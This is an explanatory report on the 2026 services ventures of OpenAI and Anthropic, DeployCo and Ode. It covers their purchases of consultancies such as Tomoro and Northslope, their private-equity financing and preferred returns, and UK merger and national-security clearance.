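# The AI services firms bought by the OpenAI and Anthropic ventures in 2026

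## The May 2026 report and the two ventures behind it

In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, each worked with outside investors to set up a services venture, a company that installs AI in other businesses. Their main partners were private equity firms, which buy companies with pooled funds, improve them and sell them. Both ventures soon began buying AI services firms, the consultancies and engineering firms that other companies pay to build and install AI systems.

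On 5 May, Reuters reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic ventures in talks to buy AI services firms, sources say* that OpenAI's venture was in advanced stages on three purchases and that Anthropic's venture was also in talks, citing people familiar with the matter. Five of these people said OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to bring in hundreds of engineers and consultants. The sources expected the ventures to spend most of their money, roughly $4 billion for OpenAI's and $1.5 billion for Anthropic's, on buying engineering services and consulting firms.

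All of this came from unnamed sources, who asked for anonymity because the information was private. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. The only person who spoke on the record was Jon Gray, president of Blackstone, an investment firm that co-founded Anthropic's venture. He spoke about the shortage of skilled people who can put AI to work in companies, but gave no details of any purchase.

Later announcements confirmed much of the report. Six days afterwards, OpenAI confirmed the $4 billion and the 19 outside partners Reuters had reported, and disclosed a first purchase. One source had expected the launch the week of the report, but it came the following Monday. The three advanced deals are harder to check because Reuters named no targets. OpenAI's venture has since announced two purchases, Tomoro in May and Northslope in July, and it is not known whether Northslope was one of the three.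 No third purchase is publicly known as of early December 2026, so at least one set of talks either ended without a purchase or has stayed private.

### DeployCo and Ode

OpenAI's venture is the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, which it controls and majority-owns. In its launch statement, OpenAI (2026) described DeployCo as a standalone business unit that would also work as an extension of OpenAI, with engineers in close contact with OpenAI's research and product teams. This contact is part of the sales pitch, because DeployCo's engineers are supposed to know where the models are heading and design systems that improve as new models arrive.

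Anthropic's venture is called Ode with Anthropic, or Ode. It had no name when Anthropic, Blackstone, the private equity firm Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs announced it. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes the venture's intended customers as mid-sized companies, such as community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems, that lack the staff to build and run advanced AI systems themselves. TNW's *Anthropic’s enterprise venture has bought its second consultancy in four months* (2026) reports that Ode's engineers default to Claude but use rival models where Claude does not fit.

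The main events so far run as follows.

- March 2026: OpenAI was in advanced talks with the private equity firms TPG, Advent International, Bain Capital and Brookfield, according to the Reuters story carried in LexisNexis' *OpenAI courts private equity to join enterprise AI venture, sources say*. Anthropic was holding similar talks with a group that included Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman.
- 4 May: Anthropic and its partners announced their venture.
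- 5 May: Reuters reported that both ventures were in talks to buy services firms.
- 11 May: OpenAI launched DeployCo and said it had agreed to buy Tomoro.
- 21 May: Anthropic's venture made its first purchase, Fractional AI, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026) reported.
- 8 July: DeployCo agreed to buy Northslope, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).
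- 15 July: Hellman & Friedman (2026) and the other founders introduced Anthropic's venture under the name Ode.
- 20 August: Ode announced that it had bought Casper Studios, as Millward (2026), in *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*, reported. This is the latest purchase by either venture known as of early December 2026.

### Why a model developer wants consultants

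A company that buys access to an AI model gets a general tool, which someone has to connect to the company's records, internal software and access rules. Someone also has to decide which tasks to hand over, test the results and change the system when the business changes. Reuters pointed out that selling AI to companies still takes a great deal of skilled labour, which is awkward for the industry because investors often see AI as a high-margin software business that could make consultants unnecessary.

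Anthropic's launch statement describes a hypothetical client, a group of physician practices whose clinicians spend hours each day on documentation, medical coding, compliance reviews and prior authorisations, the approvals that insurers require before some treatments. The venture's engineers would work with the clinicians and IT staff to build tools that fit their existing routines. The engineers cannot do this from a distance because only the clinicians know where the time goes in a shift.

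Adoption figures suggest that many businesses have not got far with AI by themselves. Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up enterprise push* (2026) cited Goldman Sachs analysts who found that 20% of US businesses had adopted AI tools, mostly to help with a small number of tasks. Goldman Sachs has invested in both ventures, so it has a financial interest in the conclusion that businesses need help. Axios reported in March, in *Private equity is partnering with Big AI*, that more than a few chief executives had complained of losing time and money on failed AI experiments. Cost and worries about security may also slow adoption, and more engineers would only partly address them.

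The developers meet some of the demand with their own staff. Anthropic has an in-house team that helps customers get more out of Claude, but that team can grow only so far, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity*. Recruiting is slow when everyone wants the same people, and by late June *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers* (Liang, 2026) described a race among AI companies to hire them. Buying a services firm avoids some of this recruiting, because the buyer gets a team that has already worked together and knows how to run a customer project, provided the team stays after the sale.

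The private equity firms supply customers as well as money. Each firm owns all or part of a set of businesses, called portfolio companies, and many of these do not know how to use AI well. An AI developer that partners with the firm can reach dozens of them without approaching each one separately. Anthropic also hopes to turn early projects into templates that its venture can reuse, which would reduce the labour each new customer needs. The private equity firms have a defensive motive too, since their portfolios include many software companies that AI threatens.

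Axios cites a loose precedent in Avanade, a joint venture that Microsoft and the consultancy Accenture formed in 2000 to install Microsoft's products in large companies. Accenture later took control of Avanade and Microsoft kept a minority stake, whereas OpenAI has controlled DeployCo from the start.

Sources disagree on how far the new ventures compete with consultancies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry*, saw Anthropic's venture as a direct competitor to the world's largest consulting firms. Anthropic said that Accenture, Deloitte, PwC and similar partners would continue to serve the largest enterprises while the venture served mid-sized ones. But Anthropic has good reason to reassure partners who bring it business, and by August TNW was listing Accenture and Deloitte among Ode's rivals.

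### The forward-deployed engineer

Both ventures copy a practice associated with Palantir, an American data-analysis software company. Palantir has long placed engineers inside customers' organisations to build software around each customer's data and daily work. They are usually called forward-deployed engineers, or FDEs. Unlike a conventional consultant, who may leave after making recommendations, an FDE also writes the code and gets it running.

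According to OpenAI's launch statement, a typical DeployCo project begins with a short study of where AI could create the most value. The customer's managers and DeployCo then choose a few workflows to start with. The FDEs design, build and test the systems, connecting OpenAI's models to the customer's data, software tools and internal controls, until staff can rely on the result in their ordinary work. Ode's projects are similar. A small team first looks for the best use of Claude, then builds a system for that use with Anthropic's engineers.

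赵 gives some idea of the scale in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Colin Jarvis, who runs OpenAI's in-house FDE programme, said that a customer's team usually gets one to five FDEs for a few months to several years. Staff at the Spanish bank BBVA, an early customer, had spent months on an application for analysing credit risk before an OpenAI engineer showed them another way to build it, in which one set of AI agents checks the output of others. BBVA said the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%.

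The BBVA case illustrates the method fairly well, since the bank's staff already had the model and lacked the know-how. But it is weak evidence, because BBVA is a founding partner of DeployCo, the summary does not explain how the bank measured accuracy, and the engineer came from OpenAI's own staff rather than from a firm that DeployCo had bought.

Park, writing for Forkast about the Northslope purchase, goes further and calls the gap between a model and a working application a human hurdle rather than a technical one. This understates the engineering, because much of what OpenAI lists, such as linking a model to a company's databases and access controls, is ordinary technical work. The human part is finding out which work is worth doing. The Palantir connection is direct in this case, though, because Northslope's founders came from Palantir.

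### From talks to a working team

A purchase of this kind goes through four stages, which headlines often don't distinguish. During talks, neither side has committed. When a deal is agreed, the two sides have signed a contract, but the buyer does not yet own the firm. When it closes, the parties have met the conditions and the buyer owns the firm. In the last stage, integration, the acquired staff work on the venture's projects under its managers.

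Talks can change or lapse without any announcement. In March, Axios named the private equity firm Permira among those negotiating with Anthropic, but Permira was not among the investors that Anthropic named in May. The Reuters report of 5 May also describes talks. It is good evidence that the ventures were looking for firms to buy, but it gives no evidence that any particular firm had been sold.

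The gap between agreement and closing can last months, mostly because regulators may have to approve the sale. Readers could easily miss this in OpenAI's announcement about Tomoro. It promised DeployCo experienced engineers "from day one", but further down it said the purchase was subject to closing conditions, including regulatory approvals, and was expected to close "in the coming months". Tomoro's staff therefore could not have been part of DeployCo on the day of the launch. Similarly, TNW's *OpenAI buys Northslope to put its engineers inside your business* (2026) suggests a completed purchase in its headline, but the article reports an agreement that still needed regulatory clearance.

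A company that has agreed to be bought keeps its own staff and customers until the deal closes, and the buyer cannot count either as its own before then. For example, OpenAI has also agreed to buy the software company Pierre, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026) reported that the two "will remain separate and independent companies" until closing.

Ode's two purchases differ in what is known about the acquired firms' employees. Fractional AI's team forms the core of Ode together with engineers from Anthropic, and two of Fractional AI's founders run the venture. Ode also announced that it had completed its purchase of Casper Studios but, as TNW noted, did not disclose whether Casper's employees would join it. The two firms had already worked together for several clients, so some form of integration is likely but unconfirmed.

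### Purchases by the parent companies

OpenAI and Anthropic also bought companies in 2026 for their own products, and these purchases are easy to confuse with the ventures' deals. On 18 May, three days before news of the Fractional AI purchase, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was acquiring Stainless. Stainless makes tools that generate software libraries and connectors, which programmers and AI agents use to access online services. It had produced all of Anthropic's official libraries for years.

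OpenAI's purchases of this kind included Ona and Pierre, both meant for Codex, its coding product. Ona's software lets AI agents keep working in the cloud after a developer switches off their computer. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires AI agent orchestration startup Ona* (2026) reported the deal on 11 June, with no terms disclosed. OpenAI said the technology would help Codex with tasks that run for hours or days. On 4 November OpenAI announced the purchase of Pierre, whose tools for browsing files and reviewing changes were already part of the Codex app.

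Where the acquired team was to work is a better guide than the buyer's name to whether a purchase was for a venture or its parent company. OpenAI wrote that it had agreed to acquire Tomoro, while Axios named DeployCo as the buyer of Northslope. But Tomoro's engineers were to join DeployCo and work for its customers, so Tomoro also counts as a venture purchase. Stainless, Ona and Pierre make developer tools, and their technology was meant for the parent companies' products.

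## How the ventures are financed and controlled

Most of the money for the purchases comes from investment firms that bought shares in the two services ventures, DeployCo and Ode. The ventures spend it on staff, running costs and buying other firms. DeployCo has more than twice as much to spend as Ode. OpenAI controls DeployCo, but Ode's founders have not said who controls Ode.

### DeployCo's $4 billion

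OpenAI said that DeployCo would use its initial investment of more than $4 billion to expand its operations and buy firms, but it did not say how much would go to each purpose.

OpenAI named 15 of the 19 outside partners. TPG leads the group, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as co-leads. The other founding partners are B Capital, BBVA, Emergence Capital, Goanna, Goldman Sachs, SoftBank, Warburg Pincus and WCAS. Three consultancies, Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey, have also invested, although they sell some of the same services as the venture.

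Few of these investors have said how much they put in. Brookfield (2026) announced on launch day that it would invest $500 million. According to Quartz (2026), which drew on April reports by the Financial Times and Reuters, OpenAI was to invest $500 million at the start, with an option to add $1 billion later, and the outside investors were to supply the full $4 billion. But on a call with analysts in August, TPG (2026) said that more than $4 billion had been committed together with OpenAI, so the total may include OpenAI's share.

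The reported $10 billion valuation is pre-money, meaning it excludes the cash investors put in. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) adds the investors' $4 billion, so the two valuations refer to the same deal. If the investors had bought ordinary shares at that price, they would own 4/14 of the company, or about 29%, and OpenAI and any other holders, such as staff, would own the other 71%. The real split may differ because the investors did not buy ordinary shares, and OpenAI has not published the percentages. OpenAI reportedly contributed only $500 million in cash, so most of the $10 billion presumably reflects what investors expect its name, models and engineers to bring in.

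Quartz also reported that OpenAI would keep super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones. OpenAI could then give up much of its stake in later funding rounds and still outvote everyone else. DeployCo is a Delaware limited liability company, so its owners can settle most questions of voting and profit in a private contract, which OpenAI has not published.

### Ode's $1.5 billion

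Less is publicly known about Ode's finances. When Anthropic announced the venture on 4 May, it named the investors but gave no amounts or ownership shares. The $1.5 billion figure comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose report Lichtenberg cited the same day. It refers to committed capital, which investors have promised and may provide in stages.

Besides Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, the investors in Anthropic's venture are Apollo Global Management, General Atlantic, Leonard Green, Sequoia Capital and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. According to JBizNews' *Anthropic Forms $1.5 Billion Enterprise AI Services Firm* (2026), the three lead partners, presumably Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, committed roughly $300 million each and Goldman Sachs about $150 million. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reportedly Secures Over $4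 Billion For New Joint Venture* lists $150 million each for Goldman Sachs and General Atlantic, apparently for the same venture. These commitments total about $1.2 billion, which would leave about $300 million of the $1.5 billion for the other four investors. Both outlets are minor, so the split is tentative.

If the figures are right, Anthropic supplied about a fifth of the cash. It could own more than a fifth of Ode, because it also contributes engineers and a well-known name. In the July release that introduced the Ode name, Hellman & Friedman and the other founders called the company standalone and named no controlling owner. Anthropic influences the daily work, since its engineers sit within Ode's team. But no public evidence shows that it holds a majority of the votes, so it would be premature to call Ode an Anthropic subsidiary.

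### Preferred equity and the 17.5% return

Common shareholders own whatever is left after a company has paid everyone else. They have no promised return, but their gains are unlimited. Preferred shareholders collect their money before common shareholders do, often with a set return on top.

In March, Vinn and Hu of Reuters reported that OpenAI was offering private equity firms preferred equity with a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5%, well above the usual rate for such shares. The firms would also rank ahead of the venture's other partners, have some protection against losses and get early access to OpenAI's newest models. Anthropic's offer included no guaranteed minimum return. That would be consistent with common shares, but Vinn and Hu did not specify the type of share, and Ode's founders have not disclosed it.

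Vinn and Hu gave no period for the 17.5%. In April, Quartz described it as an annual return over five years, which is more plausible, since a total return of 17.5% over five years would be little more than 3% a year. The table applies the annual rate to $4 billion. Its figures are calculated from reported terms and assume that the investors pay in everything on the first day and receive nothing until the end.

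| End of year | Owed with simple return ($ billion) | Owed with compounded return ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| 2 | 5.40 | 5.52 |
| 3 | 6.10 | 6.49 |
| 4 | 6.80 | 7.62 |
| 5 | 7.50 | 8.96 |

A simple return adds $700 million a year. With compounding, each year's return also earns a return, so the investors would be owed more than twice what they invested after five years. Neither OpenAI nor its investors have said which method applies. The amount owed would be smaller if the investors paid in stages, or if some of them, such as the consultancies, held a different kind of share.

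Suppose a buyer paid $6 billion for DeployCo after five years. With compounding, the preferred shareholders would have a claim of almost $9 billion, so they would take the whole price and the common shareholders would get nothing. If the same investors had bought common shares for their $4 billion, their 29% stake would bring them only $1.7 billion. That stake would be worth more than the guaranteed minimum only if DeployCo sold for more than about $31 billion.

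In the $6 billion sale, the preferred shareholders would be short by about $3 billion. The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo* interprets the guarantee as a promise by OpenAI to make up any such shortfall. OpenAI has not confirmed this. A preferred return can also be only a first claim on whatever money the company has, in which case the investors would bear the rest of the loss.

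The final terms seem to match the March offer on the guaranteed minimum return. Axios reported at the launch that it was 17.5%, although OpenAI's announcement had not mentioned the guarantee. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) gave the rate as 17.5% a year for five years. Axios also reported a cap on the investors' profits, which Vinn and Hu had not mentioned, but did not give its level. A cap would leave more of the profit to OpenAI if the venture did very well.

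TPG declined to comment on the guarantee. The best confirmation is in the second-quarter results of Brookfield Business Corporation (2026), the listed company that led Brookfield's investment. The company reported that the investment had closed and described it as preferred equity with an "attractive contracted return". This confirms the type of share and that a return was promised, but the 17.5% figure still comes only from press reports. OpenAI did not mention early access to models in its launch statement, so that part of the offer remains unconfirmed.

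Even with these terms, at least two private equity firms declined to join either venture, Vinn and Hu reported. One was Thoma Bravo, a large owner of software companies. Its managing partner, Orlando Bravo, doubted the ventures' long-term profits and pointed out that many of the firm's companies were already using AI. Other investors argued that a large private equity firm can deal directly with OpenAI and Anthropic without putting up any capital. OpenAI may have promised a high return partly to overcome such doubts, though this is not in any of the sources.

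### Portfolio companies as customers

OpenAI said that DeployCo's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and that its consulting partners work with many thousands more. Ode's investors have a smaller network, which GIC (2026) and the other backers put at hundreds of companies. All of these companies are possible customers, but an owner's investment in a venture does not oblige a company to sign a contract with it.

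TPG partner David Trujillo likewise told Bloomberg Television that TPG's companies could work with other AI providers if they chose, as reported in Private Equity Wire's *TPG frames OpenAI partnership as standard operating model for PE firm*. Still, an owner can make introductions and put AI on the agenda at board meetings. Brookfield expects to use DeployCo across the companies it operates. TPG said in August that DeployCo had begun working with Conservice, a TPG company that manages utility bills, to automate bill intake and the handling of problem cases.

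In July, 赵 reported that DeployCo was still choosing its first customers and would give priority to businesses that had long worked with OpenAI, so the investors' companies may not be served first.

Ode reportedly works with several dozen companies. About half belong to its investors' portfolios, including at least six to Blackstone's. These figures come from Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), an AI-written French summary of The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*. Nobody checked the summary before publication. If the figures are correct, the investors have been a major source of work, but Ode can also find customers without them.

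Private equity firms have their own reasons to send customers to the ventures. They plan to sell their portfolio companies eventually, and Lichtenberg cites a finding that 85% of buyers now consider AI-enabled finance capabilities when they value a business. An investor in a venture could also gain from both a more efficient portfolio company and its stake in the venture. This gives it a reason to favour the venture over a cheaper or better supplier, although there is no reported case of this.

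The AI developers want to keep these customers beyond a single project. Matt Kropp of Boston Consulting Group told Vinn and Hu that a company finds it much harder to switch to a competitor once it has built a customised model into its systems.

### How the ventures expect to earn money

A source familiar with OpenAI's financial plans told Vinn and Hu that DeployCo would earn money from fees for installing AI, a share of the revenue from products it develops and deploys, and part-ownership of the new products it creates. The source said OpenAI expected the venture to become profitable. Installation fees depend on how many engineers are at work. Revenue shares and part-ownership could keep bringing in money after the engineers leave, so they matter more if DeployCo is to grow faster than its headcount. OpenAI has not disclosed how much income it expects from each.

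Ode's current contracts are simpler, according to Le Fil IA. Most clients pay a fixed fee for a custom tool, which they own and can resell without paying royalties. LogicGate, which makes risk and compliance software, paid a fixed fee of a few million dollars for an AI agent that it now sells to other companies. Ode therefore gives up the continuing income that OpenAI planned for DeployCo. These terms may help Ode win work, because Anthropic's own engineering team tries to keep the software it builds and license it to the customer, and some companies have refused that condition.

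Ode would like more clients to pay according to results, but fewer than 10% currently pay performance bonuses. Ode and the client must first agree on a measure of the gain, a baseline and a target. Ode negotiates these after signing the contract, once an exploratory phase has produced some data. Blackstone's staff prefer bonuses tied to the operating profit of a particular division, and they rejected a proposal from some Ode executives to invest in clients alongside Blackstone. For now, all of Blackstone's companies that use Ode pay fixed fees.

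The parent companies can benefit in other ways. Vinn and Hu's sources said a joint venture could absorb the high upfront cost of sending engineers to customers, which would ease the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic before they sell shares to the public. This may help OpenAI's cash position more than its published accounts, since a company normally has to include the costs of a business it controls. Customers will also pay to use the models, and that money presumably goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, OpenAI could do well from DeployCo even if the venture made little profit.

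### What the structure means for buying firms

OpenAI can probably approve DeployCo's purchases without the other investors' agreement, judging by its majority and its reported super-voting shares. Cooley, the law firm that advised OpenAI, also says in *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro* that OpenAI made the Tomoro agreement itself. Vinn and Hu's sources expected many of the smaller investors to have no board seat, so any investor influence would lie mainly with lead partners such as TPG. Preferred shareholders sometimes negotiate a veto over large purchases or new debt, but no one has reported such a right at DeployCo.

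Ode's founders have not disclosed who must approve its purchases. Ode has no declared controlling owner, so a large deal may need agreement among Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. The investors can help find firms to buy. MarketScale, citing TechCrunch, reported that Blackstone noticed Fractional AI while working with consultancies and AI firms across its portfolio companies.

The promised 17.5% return probably puts some pressure on DeployCo to buy firms quickly. If the return applies to the full $4 billion, the investors' claim grows by at least $700 million a year, far more than the money could earn in a bank. DeployCo can invest the money faster by buying firms than by recruiting.

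But the same return is a reason not to overpay. A firm bought for $100 million would have to add $17.5 million in profit each year to cover the return on its price. At an assumed 20% profit margin, that would take $87.5 million in annual sales. A services firm would struggle to reach that if its best engineers left after the sale. The pressure would also be weaker if DeployCo did not have to pay the investors until the end of the five years, or if OpenAI covered any shortfall.

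The pace of purchases so far does not suggest a rush. DeployCo has announced no purchases since July. Ode has bought as many firms as DeployCo, though its investors had no such guarantee in the terms reported in March.

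## OpenAI's purchases: Tomoro and Northslope

DeployCo's two purchases are quite different. Tomoro is a London consultancy that had worked alongside OpenAI since 2023. Its best-known products are assistants that talk to its clients' customers. Northslope is an American firm whose founders came from Palantir and whose applications run on Palantir's software. The Tomoro deal had probably closed by late August 2026, but it is unclear whether the Northslope deal has.

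### Tomoro before the sale

Ed Broussard, a Scottish entrepreneur, launched Tomoro in November 2023. AI Magazine (2026) dates the launch to October, so the firm may have started work a few weeks before its public launch. Broussard had previously built Mudano, a data and AI consultancy that Accenture bought in 2020 for an undisclosed sum. The Next Web's *These AI agents could cut your workweek to just 3 days* (2023) describes him as Tomoro's founder. Silicon Scotland calls him a co-founder, which is more accurate because Sam Netherwood, the head of design, is also a co-founder.

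In his first pitch, Broussard proposed cutting the working week at large companies to three days within five years by giving staff AI agents, programs built on language models that can make decisions within set limits. He called the agents synthetic employees. Silicon Scotland reported that Tomoro expected them to reduce the hours people worked by about 40% by 2029 and to make workplaces up to eight times as efficient. In 2026, OpenAI repeated none of these claims and described Tomoro as an applied AI consulting and engineering firm.

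Tomoro's first client was PremFina, a British company that finances insurance premiums. PremFina's chief technology officer, Tony Livesey, said the company was already adding AI to its services but needed someone with hands-on expertise to go further. DeployCo now hopes to meet much the same need in larger companies.

From its first week, Tomoro described itself as working "in alliance" with OpenAI. The launch coverage did not explain the terms, such as whether OpenAI sent clients to Tomoro or owned any of its shares. In their work for the airline Virgin Atlantic, OpenAI supplied the model and Tomoro built the product around it. Netherwood told The Register, in an interview excerpted in Briefly's *Virgin Airways AI travel bot*, that the airline had hired Tomoro and already had its own agreement with OpenAI. By May 2026, OpenAI had had two and a half years to see how Tomoro worked, which probably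 made it a less risky purchase than an unfamiliar firm.

The firm's monthly revenue rose more than tenfold in a year, according to Market Briefs, a financial newsletter. The newsletter gives no starting figure, so the increase could be from a very small base. It lists offices in London, Edinburgh, Manchester, Singapore, Sydney and Melbourne.

### What Tomoro built for its clients

When OpenAI announced the purchase, it named three of Tomoro's clients: Virgin Atlantic, the supermarket chain Tesco and the Finnish mobile game studio Supercell, which makes Clash of Clans.

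The Virgin Atlantic project is the best documented. It began with a trial version that took about six weeks. Tomoro used it to test whether customers would find talking to an AI useful and how the conversation might feel to them. Virgin Atlantic later put the finished assistant, Concierge, on its airline and holiday websites, ahead of a new mobile app planned for 2026. Customers can type, tap or talk. Concierge recommends flights and holidays, and answers questions about the airline's loyalty scheme and practical matters such as the baggage allowance for infants. Much of the work was design rather than engineering, because Tomoro had to adapt the airline's style of service to a chatbot.

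Tomoro helped Tesco build an assistant in the supermarket's app that plans meals and fills a shopping basket. The firm had worked on it with Tesco's app, data science and engineering teams since autumn 2025, according to Decision Marketing's *Tesco enlists 280,000 staff for trial of AI shop assistant*. The trial opened on 9 April 2026, according to Retail IT Insights' *Tesco Launches Large-Scale Colleague Trial Of New AI Assistant* (2026), and about 280,000 employees could join. OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro about a month later.

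Supercell uses a support agent that players can reach from inside its games. Market Briefs reports that the agent "handled 110 million users" within 12 weeks of its launch. That would average about 1.3 million new players a day if all of them had asked for help, so the figure is more likely the number of players who could open the agent. Market Briefs does not report how many did or how often the agent solved their problem.

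OpenAI described Tomoro's work for these companies as spanning "mission-critical workflows". The phrase overstates the importance of a meal planner on trial with staff, but it fits Concierge better because an airline depends on bookings. All three known products deal with consumers, whereas DeployCo offers to rebuild a company's internal operations. Some of the skills carry over, because an assistant that books flights or fills shopping baskets has to work with the client's systems. Tomoro may also have done internal projects that its clients prefer not to publicise. Market Briefs names the NBA, Red Bull and the investment manager Fidelity International as further clients but does not describe what Tomoro built for them.

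### From agreement to closing

OpenAI announced the Tomoro agreement on 11 May 2026, the day it launched DeployCo. Tomoro's law firm, Travers Smith, described the deal as DeployCo's founding acquisition and said it was still subject to customary closing conditions. These usually include any legally required approvals and a promise that nothing important has gone wrong at the acquired firm since signing. Buyers of consultancies often also require certain key people to sign new contracts.

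Travers Smith's team included specialists in employment law and share option schemes. Options let employees buy shares at a fixed price, and employees often can't cash them in until the company is sold. The team's makeup therefore suggests that at least some of Tomoro's staff stood to gain from the deal, although neither side has published the terms. It also matters to DeployCo whether staff were paid at once or have to stay for some years to collect their money.

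The main evidence that the Tomoro deal closed comes from another law firm, Slaughter and May, which advised OpenAI on UK competition and foreign investment law. The firm wrote in an undated notice, online by 26 August 2026, that the acquisition "brought" Tomoro's engineers and deployment specialists into DeployCo. A closing by then would fit OpenAI's forecast in May that the deal would close "in the coming months".

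Slaughter and May's sentence is nearly identical to one in OpenAI's launch announcement, which Cooley also used in May, but it uses the past tense where OpenAI and Cooley wrote "will bring". The most likely reason for the change is that the deal had closed, since competition lawyers know the difference between signing and closing. However, this inference relies on one verb, and law firms habitually describe completed assignments in the past tense. The firm's assignment could have ended before the sale closed.

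Neither OpenAI nor Tomoro is known to have announced a closing date. The most likely place to find one is Companies House, the UK's public company register. British companies must report new directors and changes in who controls them, usually within about two weeks, and the forms give the date each change took effect. Filings that show new directors and a new controlling owner on the same day would be much better evidence of the closing date than a lawyer's notice.

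### How the UK clears a deal of this kind

A foreign company that buys a British AI firm has to consider two separate sets of rules. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces merger control, which protects competition, while a government minister makes the decisions on investment screening, which protects national security. Either the CMA or the minister can block a deal that the other has cleared.

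| | Merger control | National security screening |
|---|---|---|
| Main law | Enterprise Act 2002 | National Security and Investment Act 2021 |
| Who decides | The CMA | A minister, advised by Cabinet Office officials |
| Test | Would the deal substantially lessen competition? | Does the deal pose a risk to national security? |
| Must the buyer notify? | No | Yes, if the firm does certain work in a listed sector |
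| First review | Up to 40 working days | Up to 30 working days |
| In-depth review | 24 weeks, plus up to 8 more | 30 working days, plus 45 more, and longer if the buyer agrees |
| Closing before clearance | Allowed unless the CMA forbids it | The purchase is void if the buyer had to notify |
| What becomes public | Formal investigations and their outcomes | Orders that block a deal or attach conditions, but not routine clearances |

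The CMA can examine a deal only if it meets one of several size thresholds. Under the rules in force since January 2025, the simplest is that the target has UK sales of more than £100 million a year, which is very unlikely for a firm of about 150 people. Another is that the two companies together supply at least a quarter of some product or service in the UK and the deal increases that share. The CMA has a lot of freedom in defining the product or service, but Britain has many consultancies that install AI.

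A third test fits OpenAI better. It applies when one company already supplies at least a third of some product or service in the UK and has UK sales above £350 million, provided the other company has some connection to the UK. The two companies don't have to be competitors. Parliament added this test to catch large companies that buy small but promising ones. ChatGPT might well give OpenAI the one-third share, but it is harder to tell whether OpenAI's UK sales were high enough, because the companies and lawyers gave no figure in their statements about the deal.

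In 2024 the CMA treated the transfer of a team as a merger when it examined Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, an AI developer, together with a licence to Inflection's technology. It decided that it had the power to review the arrangement, then cleared it. Tomoro is an easier case legally because OpenAI was buying the whole company.

If the CMA had looked closely at Tomoro, it would probably have asked whether clients were losing an independent adviser. A consultancy owned by OpenAI has less reason than a neutral one to recommend Claude or Gemini when they suit the job. But Tomoro had tied itself to OpenAI from the start, and clients who want neutral advice can go to many other firms. An in-depth investigation therefore seems unlikely, although a buyer might still send the CMA a short briefing to find out whether it was interested.

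National security screening works differently because some buyers must notify. The law lists 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI. Anyone buying more than 25% of a company that does certain kinds of work in these areas needs approval first, whatever the company's size or the buyer's nationality. A buyer who goes ahead without approval risks a fine of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher, and individuals can face prison.

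The AI listing in the 2021 regulations covers a company only if it does AI research, or develops products that use AI, for one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security. An assistant that plans dinners or recommends holidays does not obviously serve any of these. But the first purpose is broad, and a single project could be enough, such as a system that detects suspicious payments for a bank. The government consulted in 2025 on revising the definitions, so the wording that applied in May 2026 may have been slightly different.

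Lawyers often advise buyers to notify when it is unclear whether they must, since a mistake can make the purchase void. A buyer can also notify voluntarily, which has some value even for a harmless deal because the minister can otherwise call it in for review up to five years after it closes. The minister considers what the target does, who the buyer is and how much control the buyer gains. An American company buying a maker of shopping and travel assistants would not normally cause much concern, and the government lets the great majority of notified deals proceed after the first review.

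### What is known about Tomoro's clearance

Lawyers for both OpenAI and Tomoro advised on competition and foreign investment rules. This does not establish that either side filed for approval, because the lawyers may have concluded that one or both sets of rules did not apply. OpenAI's wording in May, "applicable regulatory approvals", does not specify which approvals, if any, were needed. None of the statements by OpenAI or the three law firms names an authority, a filing date or a decision.

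If the deal closed by 26 August, it could have gone through a first national security review, or even a short in-depth one. A full extended assessment would not have fitted unless OpenAI had notified the government before signing, which the law allows. If OpenAI had notified on the day it signed and officials had accepted the form at once, the first review would have ended by 23 June. If the minister had then called the deal in, the next 30 working days would have run until 4 August, and the 45-day extension until 7 October.

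An in-depth CMA merger investigation after a 40-day first review would have lasted into December. OpenAI could legally have closed the purchase in the meantime, but the CMA usually orders the two businesses to stay separate while it investigates a completed deal. Tomoro's staff could hardly have joined DeployCo under such an order. A closing by August therefore suggests that the CMA either cleared the purchase quickly or never opened a formal case.

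The purchase of Tomoro may also have required a merger filing in Australia, where the company has offices in Sydney and Melbourne. Australia made merger notification compulsory above certain thresholds in January 2026. Tomoro's Australian sales may have been far too small to meet them, and no one involved has mentioned a filing there.

### Northslope and its ties to Palantir

Palantir alumni founded Northslope in 2024, and its main offices are in New York, London and Denver. Bill Ward, its founder and chief executive, was a forward-deployed engineer at Palantir. Palantir alumni make up more than 90% of the team, according to Built In Dublin's recruitment listing, *Northslope*. DeployCo copied Palantir's way of working, so buying Northslope gives it people who learned that approach at Palantir.

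Northslope uses three Palantir products to build applications for particular groups of workers. Foundry brings together data from a company's separate systems, Gotham does similar work for defence and intelligence agencies, and AIP connects language models to this data. TechIntelPro lists applications that help healthcare providers detect cancer earlier, aerospace manufacturers build and fly rockets, and energy producers deliver more renewable power.

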